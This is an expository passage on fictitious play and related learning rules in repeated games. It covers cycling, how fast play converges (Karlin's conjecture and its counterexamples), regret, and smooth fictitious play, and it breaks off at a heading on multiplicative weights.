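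Sparrow and colleagues studied how continuous-time play changes as the payoffs are gradually varied. In their game, A earns β for being one colour ahead of B, and B loses β when the colours match, so β = 0 gives Shapley's game. Up to β ≈ 0.618, most starting points still lead to Shapley's cycle. At that value, rescaling makes the game zero-sum, and play converges. Between about 0.618 and 0.915 the players switch erratically, and above that they fall into a different cycle, in which both try to be one step ahead. In *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (2009), van Strien and Sparrow proved that the erratic behaviour is chaotic and that small changes in the payoffs don't remove it.

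Convergence to a mixed equilibrium may therefore be the exception in larger games. Krishna and Sjöström proved in 1998 that, for almost all payoffs, fictitious play can't converge in a regular cycle to an equilibrium where both players mix more than two actions. There is also a conjecture that an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions is stable under continuous fictitious play only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

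### What the cycling players earn

Players can do better when fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium. In the table above, A scores 46 times in 118 rounds and B 72 times, while equilibrium play would give each about 39. In the long run, each player's average moves between about 0.41 and 0.59 per round. It stays above the equilibrium average of 1/3 because the players' choices never lead to a cell where nobody scores.

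Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) explain such gains in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, using the same step as the zero-sum proof. In continuous time, A's highest total grows at a rate equal to A's current payoff, whatever B's payoffs are. A's average payoff therefore approaches what a best response to B's frequencies would earn. In Shapley's game, this is the largest of B's three colour shares, which is at least 1/3 and equals 1/3 only at equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien prove that, for every β between 0 and 1, both players earn more than their equilibrium payoffs in the long run, unless they start at the equilibrium and stay there.

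The step does not always hold when play happens in separate rounds. In the demand-or-yield game, a best response to the opponent's frequencies would earn 2/3, but the players earn nothing. They switch every few rounds, and the small error at each switch never averages out. In Shapley's game, the switches become so rare that the error does average out.

The comparison also depends on payoffs that have no effect on play. If we add a constant to everything A can earn against one of B's actions, A's best responses stay the same, and so does the path of fictitious play, but the equilibrium payoff may change. Ostrovski and van Strien show that any game whose only equilibrium uses every action can be adjusted in this way until cycling gives both players a higher payoff than equilibrium. In a search of random games with three actions each, they also found one where almost all starting points lead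 to a cycle that is worse for both, with average payoffs of around −0.5 and −0.25 against an equilibrium payoff of 0. They conjecture that such games are rare.

### Jordan's three-player game

With three players, fictitious play can cycle even when each player has only two actions. In Jordan's 1993 example, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to show heads half the time.

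If all three players start by showing heads, only player 3 would gain by switching, and eventually does. Once player 3's record has more tails than heads, player 2 switches to tails, and then player 1 does too. With all three showing tails, player 3 wants heads again, and the same sequence repeats with heads and tails swapped.

The runs between switches again grow geometrically. Player 2 switches to heads when player 3's surplus of heads begins, and that surplus builds for exactly two runs before player 3 switches to tails. The next run lasts until the surplus is gone, so, apart from ties, each run is as long as the previous two together. The lengths grow like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 each time, and each player's share of heads swings between about 19% and 81%. Sparrow and colleagues describe the cycle as stable, so nearby starting points are drawn into it too.

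### Zero-sum games in which the frequencies never settle

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria, but not that they converge to a single equilibrium. In the earlier example with a copper and a silver coin, they failed to converge only because A chose between identical actions in a peculiar way. Moon proved that in some zero-sum games they fail to converge under every tie-breaking rule.

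The theorem assumes that neither player has a strictly dominated action and that A's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size in the space of A's mixed strategies, rather than a point or a thin slice of it. It also assumes that every one of these strategies uses all of A's actions and that A's record starts outside the region, which is always true if there are no initial weights. Under these conditions, A's frequencies approach the region but never converge to any point in it.

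In Moon's simplest example, A guesses which face of a coin B will show. B pays A 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, but can instead opt out and pay 1/4 whatever A guesses.

| | heads | tails | opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| tails | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The value is 1/4. B's only equilibrium strategy is to opt out, and A can guess heads with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. If A's share of heads is strictly between these limits, B opts out. This adds the same amount to both of A's totals, so A keeps making the same guess until the share passes one of the limits.

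If A's share of heads guesses drops below 1/4, B does better by showing heads, since A rarely guesses it. Each time B does so, A's total for heads goes up by 1, and after a few rounds A switches to guessing heads. B then goes back to opting out, and A's share climbs to 3/4, where the reverse happens. Each crossing takes twice as many rounds as the players have already played, so the record triples in length each time, and the swings never get smaller.

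A tie-breaking rule could stop the drift only if A's two totals were exactly equal while the share was inside the region. Moon shows that this can't happen if A starts outside the region. A's share can't converge either. Near 1/4, B always opts out except when showing heads, which favours a guess of heads. If B showed heads often, A would guess only heads, and if B rarely did, A would keep making the same guess. In both cases the share would move away from 1/4. In larger games, this part of the proof requires a more careful count of how often B departs from opting out.

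The result applies to a narrow set of games. If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost surely unique, so the frequencies can approach only one point. Games with several equilibria arise mainly when payoffs take a few round values, as they do in many games people invent. In those games, a player who waits for their own frequencies to settle before deciding they have learned to play well may wait forever, even though the duality gap is already close to zero.

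## How fast does fictitious play converge?

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the duality gap tends to zero in every zero-sum game, but it gives no bound on how many rounds this takes. Mathematicians have worked on the speed of convergence for more than seventy years and still haven't fully determined it.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's induction implies a rate. Each step of it adds a row or a column and multiplies the number of rounds needed for a gap of ε by a constant divided by ε. It takes m + n − 2 such steps to get from a game with one cell to a game with m rows and n columns. So the rounds needed grow at most like (1/ε)^(m+n−2), which means that

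gap after t rounds ≤ constant × t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

Shapiro published this bound in 1958. It allows for extremely slow convergence. Ignoring the constant, reaching a gap of 0.01 could take 100 million rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 10^36 rounds in a game with ten actions per player.

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√t in zero-sum games of any size. Reaching a gap of 0.01 would then take around 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. With two actions per player, Shapiro's bound gives this rate, and the matching pennies run fits it, with a gap of 0.014, or about 1.42/√t, after 10,011 rounds. The conjecture also looked plausible for larger games. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* reports that simulations always seemed to show this rate, and that a close relative of fictitious play, which adds random noise to the totals before choosing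 the best action, provably achieves it. In continuous time the gap shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/t.

Karlin's conjecture is only about the gap, which can be small long before the players first use an equilibrium action. If we replace the payoff of 0.01 in the earlier game from Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein with one billionth, both players choose the wrong action for about a billion rounds, but the gap after t of those rounds is only 2/t.

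### The rate in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in favour of rock, then paper, then scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always choose the same action and have the same totals. The table gives the total each action would have earned by the end of each run.

| Run | Both play | Length | Rounds so far | Rock's total | Paper's total | Scissors' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
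| 1 | rock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | paper | 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | scissors | 5 | 9 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | rock | 7 | 16 | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 5 | paper | 9 | 25 | −7 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | scissors | 11 | 36 | 4 | −8 | 4 |

During a run of rock, rock's total stays the same, paper's rises by 1 per round and scissors' falls by 1. The run ends when paper's total overtakes rock's. After run 3, for example, paper's total has to rise from −4 to above 2, which takes seven rounds. The higher the top total, the further the next action's total has to rise, so the runs get longer.

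Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, proves that the pattern continues forever. After 3k runs, the players have played 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (6k − 1) = 9k² rounds, and the top total is 2k. In a symmetric game the gap is twice the top total divided by the number of rounds, so

gap = 4k / 9k² = 4 / (9k) = 4 / (3√t).

This falls to 0.01 after about 17,800 rounds and to 0.001 after about 1.8 million. So even at Karlin's rate, and in a game this small, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes fictitious play far more rounds than people would ever play.

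### Slowing play down by choosing how to break ties

Karlin's conjecture allowed the players to break ties in any way, even differently each time. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) used this freedom to refute it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, each player chooses one of n colours, and A earns 1 from B if the colours match and nothing otherwise. A therefore picks the colour B has chosen most often, and B picks the colour A has chosen least often. The quantity D from Robinson's proof (t times the gap) is B's highest colour count minus A's lowest.

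Suppose there are three colours, A has chosen each equally often, B has chosen blue most often, and D is currently d. Play then goes through two stages.

- For 3d rounds, A chooses blue while B chooses red and green, until B has also chosen each colour equally often.
- For the next 6d rounds, both players use only red and green. These tie for the top in B's record, and A has chosen them less often than blue. By the end, A's three counts are equal again, and the first stage can restart.

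In the second stage, the players in effect start a new game with two colours. There D grows like the square root of the number of rounds, as in matching pennies, so the stage adds an amount proportional to √d. If D gains about √D in each repetition, it is proportional to i² after i repetitions. Each repetition lasts 9d rounds, so the total number of rounds, t, is proportional to i³. The gap, D/t, therefore falls like 1/i, or t^(−1/3).

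The nesting slows convergence because D grows fastest at the start of a game, while the runs are short. If the players used two colours without interruption, the runs would keep getting longer and D would grow ever more slowly, but each restart makes the runs short again. Daskalakis and Pan then put the three-colour game inside a four-colour game in the same way, and so on, which gives a rate of t^(−1/n) with n colours. With ten colours, ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10^20 rounds.

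This happens only if the players break ties in a specific way. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished Karlin's "strong" conjecture, which they had refuted, from a "weak" one in which players break ties at random or by a fixed order of preference. Their simulations with random tie-breaking, in this game and in games with random payoffs, suggested the square-root rate.

A fixed order of preference for breaking ties restores the square-root rate in the colour game. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* proves this for every game in which A earns a positive amount when the colours match, possibly different for each colour, and nothing otherwise. The bound depends on the largest payoff but not on the number of colours. The proof resembles the calculation for rock-paper-scissors. Play alternates between two kinds of phase. Each pair of phases raises D by at most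 a constant and lasts at least as many rounds as the value of D at its start, so D can't grow faster than √t. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the square-root rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors with different stakes, provided both players start with the same action and break ties in the same way.

### Slow play without ties

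Wang refuted the weak conjecture as well, with a game that has ten actions per player and no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three blocks, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. The payoffs between blocks are small, at most 1/12 in absolute value. While the players use block 1, these payoffs slowly raise every total in block 2 and lower every total in block 3. Eventually block 2 takes the lead and the players switch to it, then later to block 3, and then back to block 1. Both players choose the tenth action in round 1, which gives the other nine totals the right starting values, and it is never a best response again.

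Within a block, the players go through the usual runs of rock, paper and scissors, and the top total rises more and more slowly. While they play the other two blocks, the payoffs between blocks return the differences among this block's totals to an earlier point in the pattern, so the players' runs are shorter when they come back than when they left.

In Wang's game, the k-th stay in a block lasts about 108k² rounds and raises the top total by about 4k. After K stays, the players have played about 36K³ rounds and the top total is about 2K². The gap is therefore about

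2 × 2K² / 36K³ = 1/(9K) ≈ 0.37 × t^(−1/3),

and Wang's simulation gave 0.36. A gap of 0.001 takes more than 50 million rounds, about thirty times as many as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Abernethy and colleagues showed that fictitious play can be slower still. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a zero-sum game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/k), again with no ties after a prescribed first action. This construction needs 11 actions for the rate t^(−1/3), 20 for t^(−1/4) and 31 for t^(−1/5), though they also found a seven-action game with the rate t^(−1/3). So no single negative power of t bounds the gap in all zero-sum games, even without ties. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the main family of games in the proof assistant Lean.

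Their games also contain nested loops but need only one copy of rock-paper-scissors. A lap is one run each of rock, paper and scissors. The laps get longer, but each raises the top total by about the same amount. In the game with the rate t^(−1/3), the q-th outer loop works as follows.

1. The players go through q laps, with the run lengths that laps q to 2q − 1 would have in the ordinary game. This takes a number of rounds proportional to q² and raises the top total by about q.
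2. An extra action, whose total has stayed just behind the leaders', takes the lead as the last lap ends. The players use it once, and this brings a group of reset actions into play.
3. The reset actions first lower the totals of all the older actions and then raise them again, until the differences among rock, paper and scissors are right for starting at lap q + 1. This also takes a number of rounds proportional to q², and the top total hardly changes.

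The next outer loop therefore starts with lap q + 1 instead of lap 2q. After q outer loops, the top total is proportional to q² and the number of rounds t is proportional to q³, so the gap falls like 1/q, or t^(−1/3). Using this game as the inner loop of a larger one gives t^(−1/4), and so on. Going from t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)) takes 2k + 3 new actions. Wang's design uses several copies of the previous game at each step, so its number of actions grows exponentially in k.

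The slow rates appear only very late in these games. In the game for t^(−1/4), the first outer loop takes about 10^67 rounds. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap is already below 10^−50 by then, because the constant in front of t^(−1/4) is tiny. The payoffs are also extreme, though Abernethy and colleagues don't claim that they need to be. Their theorem settles what can happen as t grows without limit, but it gives little reason to expect that solving an ordinary game to two decimal places will take longer than Karlin predicted. Wang's game is better evidence that fictitious play can be slow in practice, since its payoffs, apart from those of the starting action, are between −1 and 1.

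Abernethy and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is how slowly fictitious play can converge with n actions when players break ties by a fixed rule. In their games the exponent shrinks like 1/√n. Robinson's proof allows it to shrink like 1/n, and Daskalakis and Pan achieved this by choosing how ties were broken, but nobody knows whether it can happen under a fixed rule. The second is which features of a game guarantee the square-root rate. The diagonal games and the generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors have this rate, but there is no general description of the games that do.

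### Long waits in potential games

Fictitious play also reaches equilibrium in potential games, but it can take a very long time, even when both players receive the same payoff. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) show this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* with a game whose payoffs are arranged in a spiral. This is their game with four actions per player, where each cell gives the payoff that both players receive.

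| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the cell that pays 7. If the players start in the bottom left corner, which pays 1, they have to pass through every other positive cell in order, because from each one the only single change of row or column that raises the payoff leads to the next cell in the sequence.

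| Payoff | Rounds | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2–3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 7 |
| 4 | 11–37 | 27 |
| 5 | 38–173 | 136 |
| 6 | 174–989 | 816 |
| 7 | from 990 | |

Consider the run at payoff 5. When it starts, the row player's current row, row 3, has a total of 136, while row 2 has a total of zero, because the column player has never chosen a column in which row 2 pays anything. Row 2 now earns 6 per round and row 3 earns 5, so row 2 catches up by only 1 per round and needs 136 rounds. Each new action starts from zero in this way and has to make up a total that the old action has built up over all the earlier rounds. Apart from ties,

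length of the run at payoff p = (p − 1) × (sum of the two previous lengths).

With six actions per player and a highest payoff of 11, this formula gives about 4.6 million rounds before the players first reach the best cell. Panageas and colleagues prove that this delay grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however the players break ties. Once the players reach the best cell, the gap falls like 1/t. The delay therefore has a different cause than in Wang's game, where the players keep cycling through the same blocks and the frequencies approach equilibrium only gradually.

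With more players, two actions each are enough. In *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) treat each combination of n players' actions as a corner of an n-dimensional cube, so play moves along an edge when one player changes action. They use a "snake", a path along the edges in which only consecutive corners are adjacent. Everyone earns 1 at the first corner, 2 at the second and so on, and nothing off the path. At each corner on the path before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the switch leads to the next corner.

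With three players, one such path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, where each digit is one player's action. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the players spend at least (k − 1)! = 1 × 2 × … × (k − 1) rounds at the k-th corner. The longest snake for five players has 14 corners, so they would spend at least 12!, or about 479 million, rounds at the thirteenth. With n players, the longest snake's length grows in proportion to 2^n, so the number of rounds is doubly exponential in n. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that multiplicative weights can need exponentially many rounds in two-player games with a spiral of payoffs.

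### Faster variants

Fictitious play usually moves the frequencies a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the current best responses, but someone who only wants to solve a zero-sum game can choose a different fraction. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, start from a "greedy" version, which picks the fraction between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest duality gap. As long as the best responses don't change, moving a fraction η of the way multiplies the gap by 1 − η, so larger steps are better until a different action becomes a best response.

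In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step is 2/3 of the way to paper. It reduces the gap from 2 to 2/3 and leaves paper and scissors tied as best responses. If the players break the tie in favour of scissors, the next step is 1/2 and the gap falls to 1/3. The steps after that are 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the gap after j steps in total is 2/(3j). Reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes 67 steps, compared with about 17,800 rounds of ordinary fictitious play. But if the players break the tie in favour of paper, any move towards paper increases the gap, so the best step is zero and the procedure is stuck.

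Markakis and Santorinaios noticed that their computer escaped such ties only because of rounding errors. Their "almost greedy" version therefore requires every step to be at least a small δ, which breaks the tie. They prove that the gap then falls like 1/T after T steps, the same rate as in continuous time, although the constant depends on the game and can be large. In their experiments on random games with n actions per player, the gap fell roughly as n/T.

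The gain is in computation. It doesn't make fictitious play a better model of behaviour, because both players must use the same step, and finding it requires comparing the gaps that different steps would produce, which depend on both players' frequencies. Other variants are closer to something a player could do. In the anticipatory version by Cloud, Wang and Kerr, each player predicts the opponent's next action under ordinary fictitious play, adds it to the opponent's record, and responds to the updated record.

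## Why does a good learner have to randomise?

The results so far assume that every player uses fictitious play. A player who doesn't know the opponent's rule wants one that does well against every opponent. Fictitious play doesn't, and neither does any other rule that never randomises.

### Regret

Suppose that over T rounds A has chosen the actions a_1, …, a_T and B has chosen b_1, …, b_T. A's regret is

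R_T = max over a of [u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T)] − [u(a_1, b_1) + … + u(a_T, b_T)].

Player A's regret after T rounds is what A would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, if B had played the same actions, minus what A earned. Dividing by T gives the average regret, which is also the payoff of a best response to B's empirical frequencies minus A's average payoff. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret tends to zero or below, whatever the opponent does.

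Monderer, Samet and Sela point out in *Belief Affirming* that convergence to equilibrium does not imply that average regret tends to zero, or the reverse. In the demand-or-yield game, the frequencies of fictitious play converged to an equilibrium, but the players earned nothing and had an average regret of 2/3. In Shapley's game, the frequencies never settle, but average regret tends to zero.

In a zero-sum game, a best response to B's action frequencies earns at least the value of the game, whatever those frequencies are. A no-regret learner therefore averages at least the value in the long run without solving the game, and earns more if B's frequencies are exploitable.

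Even so, the promise can be weak, as Fudenberg and Levine (1995) show with two examples in *Conditional Universal Consistency*. If B alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies, A can have no regret while winning only half the rounds, although anyone who noticed the pattern would win them all. The second example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's previous action. If A always defects, A earns 5 once and 1 from then on, but has no regret because defecting was the better reply to each of B's actions. If A always cooperates, A earns 3 per round but has an average regret of 2. Regret is calculated with B's actions held fixed, although B would have acted differently if A had. Fudenberg and Levine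 therefore think this definition of regret suits players who meet anonymously and at random better than players who face each other every day.

### Following the leader

Computer scientists call one player's side of fictitious play "follow the leader", because the player always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) shows how badly this rule can do with two actions whose payoffs alternate. In the example below, ties go to action 1.

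| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | 0, ½ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1½ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2, 1½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After 1,000 rounds A has earned nothing, while action 1 would have earned 500 and action 2 would have earned 499.5.

An opponent can produce this sequence without trying to exploit the learner. In *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play* (2011), Faure and Benaïm give A an initial weight of 1/3 on heads and 2/3 on tails in matching pennies, and B alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. A's forecast always leans slightly towards the face B showed last, so A guesses wrong every time.

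A's regret comes from changes of leader. Compare A with an imaginary player who sees each round's payoffs in advance and plays whichever action will lead at the end of the round. The top total rises in each round by at most what the new leader earned in that round, so the imaginary player earns at least as much as the best fixed action. A earns the same as the imaginary player whenever the leader stays the same. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, A's regret is therefore at most the number of times the lead has changed. Fictitious play has vanishing regret in Shapley's game because the runs grow geometrically, so the lead changes less and less often. Fudenberg and Levine (1995) likewise found in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* that fictitious play does well if it switches actions infrequently.

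### Why every deterministic rule fails

A deterministic rule can fail however cleverly it uses the record of past play. The record determines A's next action, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict it. Suppose that in every round the opponent gives this action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. A's total payoff is then 0. Over T rounds with n ≥ 2 actions, there is at least one action that A chooses at most T/n times. Playing that action in every round would have given a total payoff of at least T − T/n, which is at least T/2. A's average regret is therefore at least one half, however long the game lasts.

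Randomising defeats this argument because even an opponent who knows A's rule and the whole record cannot know the next draw. If A shows heads with probability one half in matching pennies, A expects to win half the time whatever B shows. A needs to randomise only because the opponent might exploit predictable play. Hartline notes that follow the leader is optimal if payoffs are drawn from the same distribution every round, independently of the past. A fictitious player believes the opponent's moves are drawn in this way.

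### The first no-regret rules

Fudenberg and Levine credit the first no-regret rules to David Blackwell and James Hannan. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), Blackwell considered games whose payoff each round is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The player tries to steer the average list into some target set, whatever the opponent does. In Blackwell's method, whenever the average is outside the set, the player draws a flat boundary between the two and picks a mixed strategy whose expected payoff lies on the target's side of it.

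Regret fits this scheme if the list has one entry per action, recording how much more that action would have earned than A did, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Under the method, A then plays each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero.

Suppose that in matching pennies B has shown heads twice and tails once, and A has lost all three rounds and is 3 pennies down. Always showing heads would have put A 1 penny up, and always showing tails would have put A 1 penny down. A's regrets are therefore 4 for heads and 2 for tails, and A plays in proportion to these regrets, showing heads with probability 2/3. If B shows heads next, the regrets for heads and tails change by +2/3 and −4/3 on average. If B shows tails, they change by −2/3 and +4/3. In both cases 4 times the first change plus 2 times the second is zero,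 so the expected change in the regrets is at right angles to the current regrets.

The positive regrets grow slowly because the expected change in the regrets each round is at right angles to the vector of positive regrets. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most n per round on average, so after T rounds the expected regret is at most √(nT), or √(n/T) per round.

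Hannan (1957) stayed closer to fictitious play. Under his strategies, the player randomly alters the opponent's record and best-responds to the result. *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* (Chen, 1997) calls these strategies "play against past". Hartline uses a version by Kalai and Vempala (2005) to explain why this works. Before round 1, A takes a coin that lands heads with a small probability ε and flips it for each action until heads comes up. The number of tails is that action's bonus. From then on A follows the leader, with the bonuses included in the totals.

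The bonuses make it unlikely that any given round changes the leader. To see why, suppose A hands them out one flip at a time, always flipping the coin for the action with the lowest total among those still in play. Tails adds 1 to that total, and heads retires the action. Eventually only one action remains. Every other action had the lowest total when it retired, so the survivor's total is at least as high as any of theirs. With probability 1 − ε its next flip is tails, which puts it at least a full point ahead, and one round of payoffs between 0 and 1 can't overturn that lead.

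So A loses at most ε per round to changes of leader. The bonuses add a loss over all rounds of at most the largest bonus, which averages at most (1 + ln n)/ε. Adding the two losses and choosing the best ε gives an average regret of at most 2√((1 + ln n)/T), which is 0.026 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. In the alternating sequence above, A still earns nothing if the two bonuses are equal, which happens with probability only about ε/2. Otherwise the same action leads throughout and A earns half. If the opponent reacts to what A does, A should draw new bonuses every round, because the opponent could gradually work out the old ones from A's choices.

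### Smooth fictitious play

Economists came to randomised rules through a different problem. Fudenberg and Kreps wanted players' behaviour, as well as their frequencies of play, to converge to a mixed equilibrium. In ordinary fictitious play, a player almost always has a single best response. At the equilibrium the player is indifferent, so the payoffs give no reason to choose the right mixture. In Fudenberg and Kreps's 1993 solution, which borrowed an idea from Harsanyi, each player's payoffs shift every round by small random amounts that only that player sees. The player best-responds to the opponent's record using the shifted payoffs, so each choice has a definite reason but looks random to the opponent.

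In the most common version of smooth fictitious play, A chooses action a with probability

exp(β u(a, q)) / [sum over all actions c of exp(β u(c, q))],

where q is B's empirical frequencies and β measures how sensitive A is to differences in average payoff. This is the logit formula. If B has shown heads in 60% of rounds of matching pennies, heads would have earned A an average of 0.2 and tails −0.2. With β = 1, A shows heads 60% of the time, and with β = 10, 98% of the time. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary fictitious play.

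*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2002) discusses two derivations of the formula. In one, each action's payoff receives an independent random shock, and A plays the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, in which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−βx − γ)) with γ ≈ 0.577, the choice probabilities are exactly logit.

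The other derivation has no shocks but gives A a taste for randomness. A picks the mixed strategy x that maximises

u(x, q) − (1/β) × [sum over a of x(a) ln x(a)].

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of x, which is zero if A always plays one action and ln n if A plays all n equally often. At the maximum, u(a, q) − (1/β) ln x(a) is the same for every action, so x(a) is proportional to exp(β u(a, q)). Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that any smooth enough distribution of shocks has an equivalent taste for randomness. But with four or more actions, some tastes for randomness match no distribution of shocks.

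### The price of a fixed noise level

The taste for randomness leads to a bound on regret. Let V(q) be the highest value A can reach in the maximisation above. It is at least the payoff of a best response to q, so T × V(q) is at least what the best fixed action would have earned in T rounds. When B's action in round t enters the record, t × V(q) rises by A's expected payoff in that round, plus the entropy term, plus an error of order β/t that arises because A responded to the old record. The entropy term is at most (ln n)/β. Adding up the rounds,

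average regret ≤ (ln n)/β + (a constant) × β (ln T)/T.

The last term vanishes as T grows, but (ln n)/β remains. A learner can actually incur part of this loss even against a very simple opponent. Suppose β = 10 and B shows heads independently with probability 0.532 in every round. Heads is then better for A by 0.128 pennies, but A still shows tails 22% of the time, and so loses about 0.028 pennies per round forever, compared with the bound of 0.069.

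A can remove the permanent loss by raising β as the record grows, though not too fast. Faure and Benaïm prove that average regret tends to zero if β goes to infinity but never exceeds t^ν, for some ν below 1. If β = t, average regret may not tend to zero. Against the alternating opponent, A's forecast differs from one half by an amount of order 1/t. Multiplying this by t cancels the decay, so A's reaction to the latest coin never weakens. A ends up matching B in 42% of the odd rounds and 34% of the even ones, whereas always playing the same face would match in 50% of all rounds.

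Making β proportional to √t balances the two terms of the bound. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), also describe this as often the best choice for proving convergence. Since total payoffs are average payoffs times t, smooth fictitious play is closely related to multiplicative weights, which applies the same formula to totals.

### Where two smooth players end up

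Now suppose that all the players use smooth fictitious play with a fixed β. Let L(y) be A's logit response to B's frequencies y. A's own frequencies x then follow

x_{t+1} − x_t = [L(y_t) − x_t + noise] / (t + 1),

where the noise is the difference between the action A happened to draw and the probabilities A drew it from. The noise averages zero. Between rounds t and 2t there are t draws, each of which moves x by roughly 1/t, so together they shift it by only about 1/√t. Meanwhile the pull towards L(y) moves x by an amount that doesn't shrink with t. On the logarithmic time scale s = ln t, the frequencies therefore follow the equation dx/ds = L(y) − x more and more closely, with a matching equation for y.

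Replacing a random process by such an equation is called stochastic approximation. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, worked out what the equation implies about the process. The two can behave differently, because the small random jolts in the process never stop completely. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of a point that moves clockwise around a circle with a single resting spot. Without noise the point stops there, but a jolt can push it past the spot and send it round again, so the random process may circle forever. To prove convergence, one has to show that small jolts can't keep the process moving in this way.

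The equation's rest points are the logit equilibria, in which each player's mixed strategy is the logit response to the other's. They are generally not Nash equilibria, but any limit they approach as β grows without bound is a Nash equilibrium. For example, the demand-or-yield game has a logit equilibrium in which both players demand 57% of the time if β = 1 and 65% if β = 10, compared with 2/3 in the corresponding Nash equilibrium.

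Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that in every two-player zero-sum game, smooth fictitious play converges with probability one to the game's only logit equilibrium. They use a smoothed duality gap, in which each player's possible gain includes the taste for randomness, and show that it falls to zero along every path of the equation. The result covers the game in which A guesses a coin and B can opt out, where the frequencies of ordinary fictitious play never settle. With β = 10, smooth play settles with A guessing heads half the time and B opting out 86% of the time. Because the logit response changes smoothly with the record, the strategies the players use each round converge too.

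In potential games the frequencies approach the set of logit equilibria and, apart from exceptional cases, settle on a stable one. This removes the trap in the demand-or-yield game. With β = 10 the equilibrium in which both players behave alike is unstable, so random draws push them away from it until one almost always demands and the other almost always yields. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove convergence for supermodular games with a single logit equilibrium, and for symmetric games with a fully mixed evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy does better against any nearby strategy than the nearby strategy does against itself.

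Noise doesn't make play converge in every game. Benaïm and Hirsch prove that in Jordan's three-player game, play converges with probability zero for a wide range of payoffs if there isn't too much noise. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a version of Shapley's game in which both players earn 1/4 in the three cells where both originally earned zero. With β = 40 and a start close to equilibrium, play moved away into a cycle. After about 16,000 rounds, those three cells had received almost no play, whereas at equilibrium they would receive a third of it. Yet each player's long-run average regret is at most (ln 3)/40, or about 0.027.

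To help players notice an opponent's long runs, Fudenberg and Levine suggest sorting past rounds into categories, such as by the opponent's previous move, and applying smooth fictitious play only to the rounds in the relevant category. They prove that this keeps regret small within the categories if the number of categories grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A player who sorts by the opponent's previous move learns to beat an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. Sorting by one's own action controls swap regret, a stronger measure.

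But if both players in Shapley's game sort by the previous round's pair of actions, the cycle can reappear within each of the nine categories. In simulations where each player sorted only by the opponent's previous action, play converged to the Nash equilibrium.

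## How does multiplicative weights work, and what does it guarantee?

Multiplicative weights applies the logit formula of smooth fictitious play to total payoffs instead of average ones. With this change, a short proof bounds the player's regret against any opponent. When both players of a zero-sum game use the rule, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a known rate.

### The rule

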